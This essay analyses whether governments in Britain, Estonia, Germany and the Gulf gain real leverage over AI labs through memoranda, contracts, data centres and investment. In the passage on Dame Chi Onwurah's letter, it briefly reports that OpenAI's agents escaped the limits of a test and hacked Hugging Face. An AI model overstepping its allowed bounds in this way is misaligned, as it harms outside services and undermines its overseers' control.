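Most of the published spending on AI goes to companies other than the labs. In December 2025 the Government Digital Service (2026) awarded Softcat, a reseller, a £700,000 contract for six months of AI coding-assistant licences. That month, DSIT (2026) awarded Version 1, a consultancy, £3.3 million to help public bodies introduce such tools and measure their effects. The published descriptions don't name the models. If all £4 million had gone to Anthropic, it would have been less than 0.01% of the company's annualised revenue in October 2026.

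In October 2025 OpenAI also began letting business customers store their data in Britain, and the Ministry of Justice arranged to give ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to about 2,500 staff. Local storage improves the commercial terms, particularly for departments that handle sensitive records. But OpenAI already offered it in other regions and in 2025 described Britain as one of its five largest markets for paid subscribers and developers, so it had good reason to offer British storage even if no department had asked.

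### Stargate UK

The largest project to follow the memoranda was Stargate UK, a plan for data centres. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company, announced it on 16 September 2025, to coincide with President Trump's visit. Nvidia would supply the processors and Nscale would house them. OpenAI would run its models on them for customers that cared about legal jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. OpenAI committed only to consider renting the processors, up to 8,000 at first and perhaps 31,000 later.

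The partners named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, which lies in an AI Growth Zone and has about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly. For another project, at Loughton in Essex, Nscale planned to run 23,040 Nvidia processors on 50 megawatts. With similar equipment, Stargate UK would have needed about 17 megawatts for 8,000 processors and about 67 megawatts for 31,000, almost twice Cobalt Park's present capacity. The full scheme would have depended on expanding that site or on the other, unnamed ones.

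Verdict reported that OpenAI did not go ahead with renting the processors, and on 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) attributed the decision to industrial electricity prices and British copyright rules for AI. In a statement to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. It continued to expand its London office.

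OpenAI had only undertaken to explore the idea, so the pause broke no promise. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* (2026) questioned whether the project would ever have gone ahead. OpenAI had been vague about the scale of its plans, while Microsoft had announced $30 billion of spending in Britain and BlackRock £500 million at around the same time. OpenAI gave no date for resuming the project and appears not to have restarted it.

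Microsoft had made a firmer commitment, agreeing to rent the planned Loughton site from Nscale. It withdrew in October 2026, after grid officials told Nscale that they could not provide enough power until the 2030s, as Wheatley reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). A late grid connection is a different problem from expensive electricity, but the episode makes OpenAI's complaint about energy more believable. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

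If OpenAI had gone ahead, its models would have run on computers in Britain, which would have given Britain better commercial terms. OpenAI would still have owned the models and set their rules.

### Who was pressing whom?

British purchases gave the government little influence over Stargate UK, because OpenAI was the prospective customer in that project. OpenAI could withhold the investment that ministers wanted for their Growth Zones, and the government was the main party able to change the conditions OpenAI named.

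Ministers had proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Campaigners including Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, and the composer Ed Newton-Rex helped to stop the plan, according to Stan's *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (2026). OpenAI may have meant the pause to put pressure on the government, but it had not won the copyright change by September.

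The company may not have meant it that way. A company that stops building because electricity costs too much may mention copyright law simply because it wants that changed too.

Anthropic made the connection more openly in Australia, which had also signed a memorandum with it. The company tied a multibillion-dollar investment to certainty over copyright, and one politician called the proposal a "dirty deal", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). A memorandum of shared intentions evidently doesn't prevent a lab from bargaining over a country's laws.

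### Was signing worth it?

The government can reasonably say that it gave up little by signing the memoranda. It remained free to buy from anyone, and GDS did replace OpenAI's model with Anthropic's. In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, which launched the government's plan for AI agents, Kyle promised that each stage would go ahead only if the technology proved safe and reliable. Officials can therefore learn whether an assistant works before they spend much on it. If Anthropic succeeds in training civil servants to maintain the system, those staff will also be better at judging what the next supplier offers.

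Another argument for signing is that close relations bring early knowledge of new models. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from December, a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI continues to test the most capable models before their release. But the memoranda did not create this arrangement. The Anthropic text says the two sides will "continue" their research, and the OpenAI text refers to an "existing partnership".

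When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it said it was still "delivering on the commitments under our MOU" to bring advanced AI into public services, as ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* reported. This is hard to dispute, because the commitment was only to identify opportunities. Such vague wording doesn't require either the government to buy or the company to deliver.

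Critics also worry about dependence. After President Trump ordered American agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the law firm CMS pointed out that British public bodies increasingly rely on the same kind of supplier, which raises similar questions about usage terms and ethical limits. GOV.UK Chat shows that this dependence need not be permanent. The jobseeker assistant could be harder to move to another supplier because it is meant to remember each person's circumstances and guide them between services.

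The memoranda could also discourage regulation, because a government that hopes for data centres and free engineering from a company has more to lose by passing laws the company dislikes. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements. Britain already relied on voluntary commitments before it signed the memoranda, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for that approach. They may have made ministers less willing to change it, but that would be hard to prove.

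### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Onwurah's letter also concerned Matt Clifford, who had moved from advising the government to representing a lab. Clifford had advised prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which DSIT followed when it designed the tender for the GOV.UK assistant. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its government affairs outside North America, according to a press report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

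Clifford at first intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called the new job "a global lobbying role" and saw a clear conflict of interest, because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by keeping someone out of particular decisions.

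Two days later, Clifford resigned as chair. The safeguards had lasted five days, according to the headline of Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied for the government on 18 September. Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July, and in August they agreed he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Clifford wrote in his resignation letter that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

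McDonald allowed him to remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. McDonald left Onwurah's questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

The letters show that Anthropic hired someone who knew a great deal about how British ministers approach AI, and that officials thought they could manage the conflict. They don't show that he won Anthropic a contract or a change in policy. Onwurah didn't allege that he had, and DSIT had chosen Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant about seven months before he joined. Evidence of influence would have to come from later decisions, such as a contract awarded against officials' advice or a rule weakened after he lobbied against it.

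Anthropic also employs Sunak as a senior adviser. As prime minister, he set up the body that became AISI. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, considered the appointment in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. It found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made specifically about Anthropic. His decisions had affected the whole AI industry, so Anthropic could have benefited from them without having influenced him.

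## Who sets the terms in "OpenAI for Countries" and similar deals?

OpenAI wrote the offer for OpenAI for Countries, though governments may have approached the company first. OpenAI launched the program on 7 May 2025, about two months before it signed its memorandum with Britain, and aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions in a first phase. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, traced the idea to the Paris AI summit that February, where several governments had expressed interest in their own version of Stargate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

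### The offer and the price

OpenAI offered partner countries local data centres, a customised ChatGPT, a joint start-up fund and security for the models run there. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that the partner would help pay for the infrastructure. The partner would also invest in Stargate, which OpenAI first called the "global" Stargate project. Ten days later, in a paper on security, OpenAI specified that partner nations would invest in "expanding our Stargate project here in the U.S."

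OpenAI also kept control of the models. Nobody may handle them or enter the company's systems without its direct approval. It assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it and may decide that a model is too dangerous for a particular site. A country could therefore help pay for a data centre and still not receive the newest model.

The US government has a part in these decisions too. OpenAI promised to coordinate the programme with it, and said it was talking to the officials who oversee export controls, the rules on what technology American companies may send abroad. OpenAI may need the government's permission before it can agree to a partner's terms.

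At a conference in Malaysia, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the division of labour more generously: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). He also said countries could take part without the money for a giant data centre.

OpenAI also seems to have been flexible about investment in American infrastructure. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's November 2026 agreement with Chile is non-binding and specifies no investment. Chile may not have had to bargain for this, because Kwon had said only three weeks after the launch that taking part was "not just about having capital".

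### From data centres to schools

By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries and its European and educational branches, well above the original goal of ten. About half involved Stargate, and six concerned only education. The total depends largely on announcements, however. In January 2026, OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) still listed Stargate Norway among the company's work with European governments and partners, but by the summer OpenAI had begun to distance itself from large data centre projects in Norway, Britain and the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that it may have been retreating from the infrastructure plan or trying to look financially disciplined before going public.

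OpenAI was also changing its pitch. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the programme, argued in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that many countries use only a small part of what AI can already do. The most active users draw on about seven times as much of the models' reasoning ability as typical users, and he warned that countries with low use could fall behind economically. He proposed wider and deeper use of AI, which OpenAI sells.

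Schools are a large part of this effort. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that 44,000 teachers in Kazakhstan had sent 1.5 million prompts, about 34 each, in their first month with ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions. In Jordan, more than a million students had used an assistant called Siraj. In Greece, a start-up programme had chosen 21 companies from 240 applicants. These countries have gained access, and Greek founders have gained some support, but OpenAI did not publish the contract terms alongside the results. Much more is public about Estonia.

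### What Estonia bought

Estonia announced its agreement with OpenAI in February 2025, before OpenAI for Countries existed, and OpenAI later made the agreement part of the education programme. The buyer is AI Leap, a foundation set up to bring AI into Estonian schools. Its pilot year had a budget of €4 million, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The education ministry paid half, and private backers, including the telecoms company Telia, paid the rest.

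OpenAI's share of the budget is not public. The pilot covered about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, so the whole budget came to roughly €160 a person, less than the $240 that a year of ChatGPT Plus costs an individual. Estonia must have paid well below that price, but other schools do too. When it announced the deal, OpenAI described ChatGPT Edu as having "cost-effective pricing", and Oxford, Harvard and the California State University system were already using it.

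Estonia's Ministry of Education and Research began negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its announcement, *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, and eventually signed with OpenAI and Google. It also approached the French developer Mistral but found that Mistral's product wasn't ready. Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, said in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that Estonia would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria.

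Estonia required OpenAI and Google to sign data agreements for its AI programme for schools. Neither company may train its models on student data, and both must store the programme's data in data centres agreed with the government. All of it stays in Europe, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

Despite these contracts, the student launch planned for September 2025 was delayed because Estonia had no rules for protecting children's data in such an app, according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. Parliament amended the law in December, and students got access in late January 2026. Estonian law now also treats a student's chats as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without the student's consent. So some of the strongest protections came from Estonia's own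 laws, which it could have passed whichever company it chose.

### Who can change the Estonian app?

The app that Estonia gives its students behaves differently from ordinary ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, ChatGPT writes one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. It answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its replies short. It also checks for signs that a student is in trouble and suggests Estonian support services.

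Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as helping a student plan, prompting them to notice their own mistakes and asking them to explain their reasoning. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. AI Leap's own staff can revise the system instructions, the text a model receives before each conversation.

Changing these instructions does not retrain the model. In December 2025, a column in the Butler Eagle, an American newspaper, reported that OpenAI had so far mostly given Estonia stronger privacy protections, and that Estonian scientists hoped to modify the model in the coming months. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* later described the result as a version of ChatGPT with "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture", which suggests that the scientists changed the instructions and that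 OpenAI did not retrain the model for them.

Estonia gained an app with locally adapted behaviour, which it helped design. Britain's GDS similarly wrote its own instructions for Claude, but OpenAI's scientists also worked on the Estonian app.

The app uses OpenAI's latest model, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian training organisation. AI Leap therefore faces the same problem as GDS when the lab replaces a model. The 19 criteria can help it notice changes in the app, but they don't let it keep the old model or repair the new one.

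AI Leap asked the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess dangers of this kind. The assessment, which AI Leap summarises on its website, lists 12 risks. They include a foreign-controlled app conveying values that conflict with those of the Estonian state, a price rise straining the budget, and a service failure disrupting teaching. The assessors also thought that an app built entirely in Estonia might be worse and less secure than one that relies on a foreign cloud, so Estonia can reduce its dependence on OpenAI, but its students might get a poorer tutor.

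### How many students use it?

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers" in Estonia. The student figure is roughly the number of students in both year groups that took part. By March, 7,700 students had activated an account, and just under half of them used the app each week, or fewer than one in five eligible students. Teachers took it up faster, and 71% had activated the ChatGPT and Gemini accounts the programme gave them by March.

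Students rated the app poorly. Among the 182 who answered a survey, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and had a net promoter score (the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics) of −27.5. The figures are from a November 2026 report by OpenAI, summarised in PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), and the sample is small. Before the launch, Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, had asked why anyone with a device that answers everything would choose one that "asks you annoying questions instead", so some of the dislike may be a sign that the app works as intended.

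It is still unknown whether students learn more. The University of Tartu is running a 12-month randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, and OpenAI's November report included no results on learning. In that report, OpenAI advised governments to insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. Such a term would be useful in any contract, and stronger than Estonia's present arrangement, in which OpenAI helps run the trial.

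AI Leap nevertheless began expanding to vocational schools in September 2026, and Visak knew of none that didn't want to join, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

### Germany's local cloud

Germany shows how much of a national AI service can be local while the model stays American. In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP, the German business software company, announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for government offices and research institutions (OpenAI, 2025). Despite the name, the federal government was not a party to the announcement.

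SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service in Germany on Microsoft Azure technology. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI processors, half as many as OpenAI had considered renting for the first stage of Stargate UK, and to add more if demand justified it. SAP would pay for the equipment and presumably recover the money from the agencies that use the service. The partners promised to meet strict legal and security standards for data and to build applications for tasks such as managing records.

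SAP and OpenAI did not offer the German state any right to inspect the model or change its training when they announced OpenAI for Germany. They planned to launch the service in 2026, and it's not clear whether any ministry is using it yet. If it works as described, German agencies will get better commercial terms, especially on where their data goes and who runs the servers.

### Control over the building and control over the model

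Meinhardt and colleagues describe three ways American cloud companies offer governments more control. Their institute at Stanford has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which their survey covers, but their conclusions are often critical of those companies.

In the simplest arrangement, the American company still runs the cloud but adds technical protections. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. Microsoft can't read the stored data without the key, which the customer can withdraw at any time. This protects stored records better than questions sent to a model, because the model generally has to process a question in readable form to answer it.

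A second option is for a local company to run the cloud with American technology, as Delos would in Germany. France has two such companies. S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, uses Microsoft's. A French operator is harder for an American court to reach. Amazon has instead built a separate European cloud with staff who live in the EU, but it still owns the business, so the legal protection is weaker.

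The most cautious customers, such as intelligence agencies, can run a cloud on their own premises, with no connection to the company's global network or even to the internet. This gives them the best protection against the supplier switching off the service, though Meinhardt and colleagues note some doubt about how isolated these systems are.

All three arrangements affect data, premises and staff, but none gives the customer control over how a closed model is trained. A German official could know which building holds the records and which company employs the technicians, and still have no way to find out why the model refused a request.

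The French clouds are nevertheless good evidence of leverage over cloud companies, though not over labs. When choosing clouds for the state's most sensitive data, France applies a demanding security standard called SecNumCloud, which keeps data under European law and limits foreign ownership of the provider. S3NS and Bleu both set out to meet it. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, American companies offer sovereign clouds to keep their access to such markets, even though these clouds are more expensive and complicated to run. Google and Microsoft probably would not have let French companies operate their technology if French customers had been content with the ordinary service.

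### What Microsoft promises and OpenAI doesn't

Microsoft's European commitments offer customers more protection than OpenAI's national partnerships do when something goes wrong. Microsoft promises to challenge in court any order to suspend its European services, and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU privacy law. Neither promise guarantees that the service will continue, since Microsoft could lose the case. But a government would at least have a company obliged to contest the order and, in some cases, a claim for compensation.

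OpenAI's public terms for OpenAI for Countries contain no similar promise. In its principles for national security partnerships, which cover a narrower set of government customers, OpenAI reserves the right to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" if a partner persistently departs from those principles. OpenAI may have good reasons for reserving that right, since a government could use the technology to repress people, but the decision is still the company's.

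Anthropic's memorandum with Australia is a weaker comparison because, like the British memoranda, it is not a supply contract. It therefore has no equivalent of Estonia's data agreement or Microsoft's offer of compensation.

### Standard products or real bargains?

Estonia is the best case for the view that governments bargain for special terms, because it had several possible suppliers and clear demands. The table compares what Estonia received with what OpenAI offers others.

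| Term | Estonia | Other OpenAI customers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | The agreement forbids it | OpenAI made the same promise when it launched ChatGPT Edu in 2024 |
| Where data is stored | Agreed data centres in Europe | European storage is available to business and education customers |
| System instructions | AI Leap can revise them | Customers can write their own |
| Research on learning | A national randomised trial | OpenAI offers research partnerships to all countries in its education programme |
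| Design help from OpenAI's scientists | Yes, alongside Estonian researchers | Rare; OpenAI calls Estonia's the only customised high school version |

Most of these terms were already available to customers, and the design help is the only clear exception. A written agreement with a government may be easier to enforce than a general promise to customers, which would be a modest improvement in commercial terms.

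Estonia's money can't explain why OpenAI adapted the app. Even if the company had received the entire €4 million, that would have been less than 0.02% of its annualised revenue by August 2026. But Estonia had other things to offer. It was the first government to adopt ChatGPT Edu, its researchers knew how to measure learning, and it could enrol every upper secondary school in a trial. OpenAI now uses Estonia as an example when it recruits other countries. If OpenAI had refused to adapt the app, Estonia could have relied on Google, which would then have had that example to show other countries.

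That gave Estonia some leverage, but it depended heavily on joining early. Kazakhstan has far more teachers on ChatGPT Edu than Estonia does, and a country that joins now would probably find it harder to get the same attention.

There is no public evidence that Estonia made OpenAI give up a term it wanted to keep. The closest case is a change in how the app responds to young people in distress. Visak said AI Leap was pushing its partners to replace generic advice, such as calling the American emergency number, with Estonia's emergency number and youth services. The app now directs students to Estonian help. Estonia probably got this change sooner by asking, but OpenAI had no reason to resist it, since an American number doesn't help an Estonian teenager.

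Deals for restricted cybersecurity tools also appear to follow a common pattern. Within about a month in 2026, OpenAI arranged what it calls trusted access, which the public doesn't have, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and several EU bodies. It reached so many agreements so quickly that it was probably applying one policy to friendly governments rather than bargaining separately with each.

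Estonia's bargaining position will matter most when it renegotiates the price. Its teachers already have accounts with both ChatGPT and Gemini, so OpenAI can't assume they will stay. The student app would be harder to replace, because OpenAI helped build it. But Estonians wrote the 19 criteria, and AI Leap could use those criteria to test another company's model before deciding whether to switch.

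## Do the Gulf states' capital and energy buy more than other countries' contracts?

Estonia could withhold little from OpenAI except a small contract and the good example it set for other countries. The Gulf states are customers, but they also supply money, electricity and building sites, which the labs need to grow. During a shortage of computing power, a lab can replace a lost customer more easily than a lost supplier, so if any middle power can buy influence over a lab, it should be a Gulf state.

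The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs MGX and controls G42, the company that leads the country's main data centre project. He can therefore trade, for example, an investment for a better cloud service, whereas a British or Estonian official would have to negotiate each separately.

### A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi

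OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI computers, in May 2025. According to Tech Gist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE*, G42 is developing the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the processors, and Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The cluster should eventually draw one gigawatt of power, a tenth of what OpenAI planned in January 2025 for Stargate in the United States.

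Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a five-gigawatt campus. By October 2025 the Emirati side was discussing the other four gigawatts with additional American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon (2026) noted in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Few countries could offer that much power, and Britain can't yet supply enough for even Nscale's far smaller site at Loughton.

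Epoch AI's data centre directory entry, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, which would make OpenAI a tenant. It isn't clear how much of the capacity Emirati organisations could use. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described the campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers".

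The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus are late. The National (2025) reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign fund Mubadala, had promised them for the third quarter of 2026. By June the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, still showed no capacity running and projected the full 200 megawatts for 1 December. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the site may have been further along, but none of the partners appears to have announced an opening.

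War has also made the site less attractive. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the later phases around the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

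OpenAI also promised that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". People there could already use ChatGPT, and the announcement did not explain what they would gain.

### Who is exposed once the site is built?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government's bargaining position can improve after a foreign company builds a mine. The company can take its money elsewhere before it builds, but it can't move the finished mine, so the government can then raise taxes or rewrite the terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

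The Emirati side seems to be paying for the data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would be nearly as hard to move as a mine. Reuters put the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. If G42 owns the buildings and chips and OpenAI only rents them, a dispute could leave G42 with an expensive empty site. OpenAI would lose capacity it had planned to use, which would hurt during a shortage, but it would not have paid to build the site.

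G42 could reduce that risk by finding another tenant. A credible offer from Microsoft or Google would let it demand higher rent from OpenAI, or perhaps more computing time for Emirati users. How much it can demand depends on which tenants the US government will allow, and on the length of OpenAI's lease and the penalties for breaking it, neither of which the partners have published.

### The conditions on the chips

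Nvidia needs a US export licence to send its most advanced chips to the Gulf. The United States had restricted such exports to the UAE because of the UAE's close ties to China, The New Arab noted. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework that would let the UAE buy many more of these chips.

In exchange, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times. The White House said the Emirati-backed centres in the United States had to be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to stop the technology from reaching anyone without permission, and to work with American officials to check who uses the computers.

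Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department granted G42 a smaller first licence, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. At the power per processor that Nscale planned for Loughton, these would need about 76 megawatts, or 38% of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. Filling the rest of that phase would require further licences for G42 or its American partners, each of which Washington could refuse.

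These conditions weaken any threat the UAE could make against a lab. Suppose it asked OpenAI to permit a kind of police surveillance that the company's rules forbid, and threatened to give the site to someone else. A Chinese developer could not take the site, because the UAE has promised to cut those ties. Another American lab might have the same rule. OpenAI could also complain to the Commerce Department, which could delay the next shipment of chips and put the UAE's whole AI programme at risk.

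Washington would not always side with the lab. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American technology, so it might support the UAE in a dispute about rent or delivery dates. But in June 2026 it cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's newest models.

As part of the deal for the chips, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres. The US government could demand this because it controls the export licences. OpenAI benefits from the investment, but Washington has already given the UAE something in return, so the UAE can hardly expect concessions from OpenAI as well.

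### What the shares carry

Albergotti reported that MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. MGX bought them from existing shareholders in a secondary sale, so OpenAI received none of the money.

OpenAI needed new money the following autumn and asked for up to $30 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported that MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might invest up to $10 billion. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, but OpenAI had set it without one.

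By 6 November OpenAI had closed a first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it first sought (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). MGX and SoftBank both took part. TMTPost's news flash the same day, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, said the Emirati group was expected to invest several billion dollars, the most of any investor in the round.

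If Gulf capital has ever given its owners leverage over OpenAI, it was probably then, when the company had missed its target and might have had trouble replacing its biggest backer. But the only concession on record is the lower share price. Gulf leverage may not explain even that, since investors everywhere had become warier of AI companies that month and SoftBank took part in the same round. The lower price also benefits MGX financially without changing what Emiratis can do with ChatGPT.

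Gulf funds have also invested heavily in Anthropic. In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CNBC reported that the shares carried no voting rights. MGX helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Qatar's sovereign fund, already a shareholder, joined the $65 billion round that followed, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

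*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had made about $20 billion on Anthropic by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026. A gain of that size suggests that MGX owned more than 1% of Anthropic.

A 1% holding could not outvote the people who control Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders hold a special Class F share that will let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public purpose. The trust takes over once enough founders leave. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

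No Gulf fund is publicly known to have a board seat or special rights to information at OpenAI or Anthropic. Large private investors often negotiate a right to see accounts and forecasts, so MGX may have had one. Such a right could help MGX decide when to sell, but it would not give MGX control over what Claude refuses.

Owning shares also makes some threats expensive to carry out. If MGX holds $20 billion of Anthropic stock and a public quarrel cuts the share price by 5%, the fund loses $1 billion.

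### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Wired published the memo in *Leaked Memo* (2025). Amodei worried that investors could have influence even without voting rights. The year before, Anthropic had ruled out money from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds.

Amodei worried mainly about future funding rounds. An investor that might put in more money later gains some "soft power" because the company will not want to disappoint it. He feared that the very largest investments might be hard to get without granting other requests. He also admitted that the returns would enrich authoritarian rulers, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy.

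He accepted the money anyway because the Gulf had at least $100 billion to invest, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He would have preferred that no leading American lab take the money, but the others were already taking it, and some were prepared to put huge data centres in the region. He thought that abstaining alone would only leave Anthropic behind. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

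Amodei proposed taking only financial investments that gave investors no control. If investors asked for more than a financial stake, Anthropic would refuse, even if it raised less money as a result. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because a government that held the hardware might use it for military advantage or to pressure democracies.

An investor's threat to withhold money is weaker than the size of its investment suggests, because the lab can try to raise the money elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund withdraws $5 billion, and the lab can replace it only by selling shares at a price 4% lower. The lab must then issue shares that would have sold for about $5.21 billion at the old price, which costs its existing owners roughly $208 million. At a 40% profit margin, the lab would earn the same amount from a one-year contract worth $520 million. The fund's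 investment therefore gives it about as much leverage as a one-year contract a tenth the size.

If no other investor wants to buy, the same fund could have enormous influence, because without its money the lab might have to cancel data centres or delay a model. Amodei had more reason to worry in July 2025, when Anthropic's last funding round had valued it at $61.5 billion and $5 billion was a large sum for it. By Mowshowitz's count, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. Its public listing the next month gave it access to many more investors.

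Gulf money did change one Anthropic policy, the one on whose money it would take. Amodei disliked the change but made it because refusing would have hurt Anthropic too much, which is close to the definition of leverage. No Gulf government had to make threats, because Anthropic could see what its rivals were gaining.

No public evidence shows that the investors then won a change in Claude or in Anthropic's rules for customers. It would be a clear sign of influence if the company dropped its opposition to large training clusters in the Gulf, or allowed a security service there to do something it forbids elsewhere. Soft power could also leave little evidence, if staff avoided proposals they expected a big shareholder to dislike.

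### The four agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements with organisations there. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carried the state news agency's account, which gives no prices. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, is a party to three of the four.

| Abu Dhabi partner | What OpenAI provides | What the partner provides |
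|---|---|---|
| ADNOC, the state oil company, with Inception42 | Models for operations, investment and commercial decisions | OpenAI's first customer in the energy industry, by the official account |
| Abu Dhabi Government | Models that help officials check applications against the rules | Its regulations, and a working pilot on food imports |
| Mubadala, with Inception42 | Models for analysing investments and risks | A sovereign investor as a customer |
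| Inception42 | Models and engineering help, for five years | Consultants, and help selling to businesses, schools and government |

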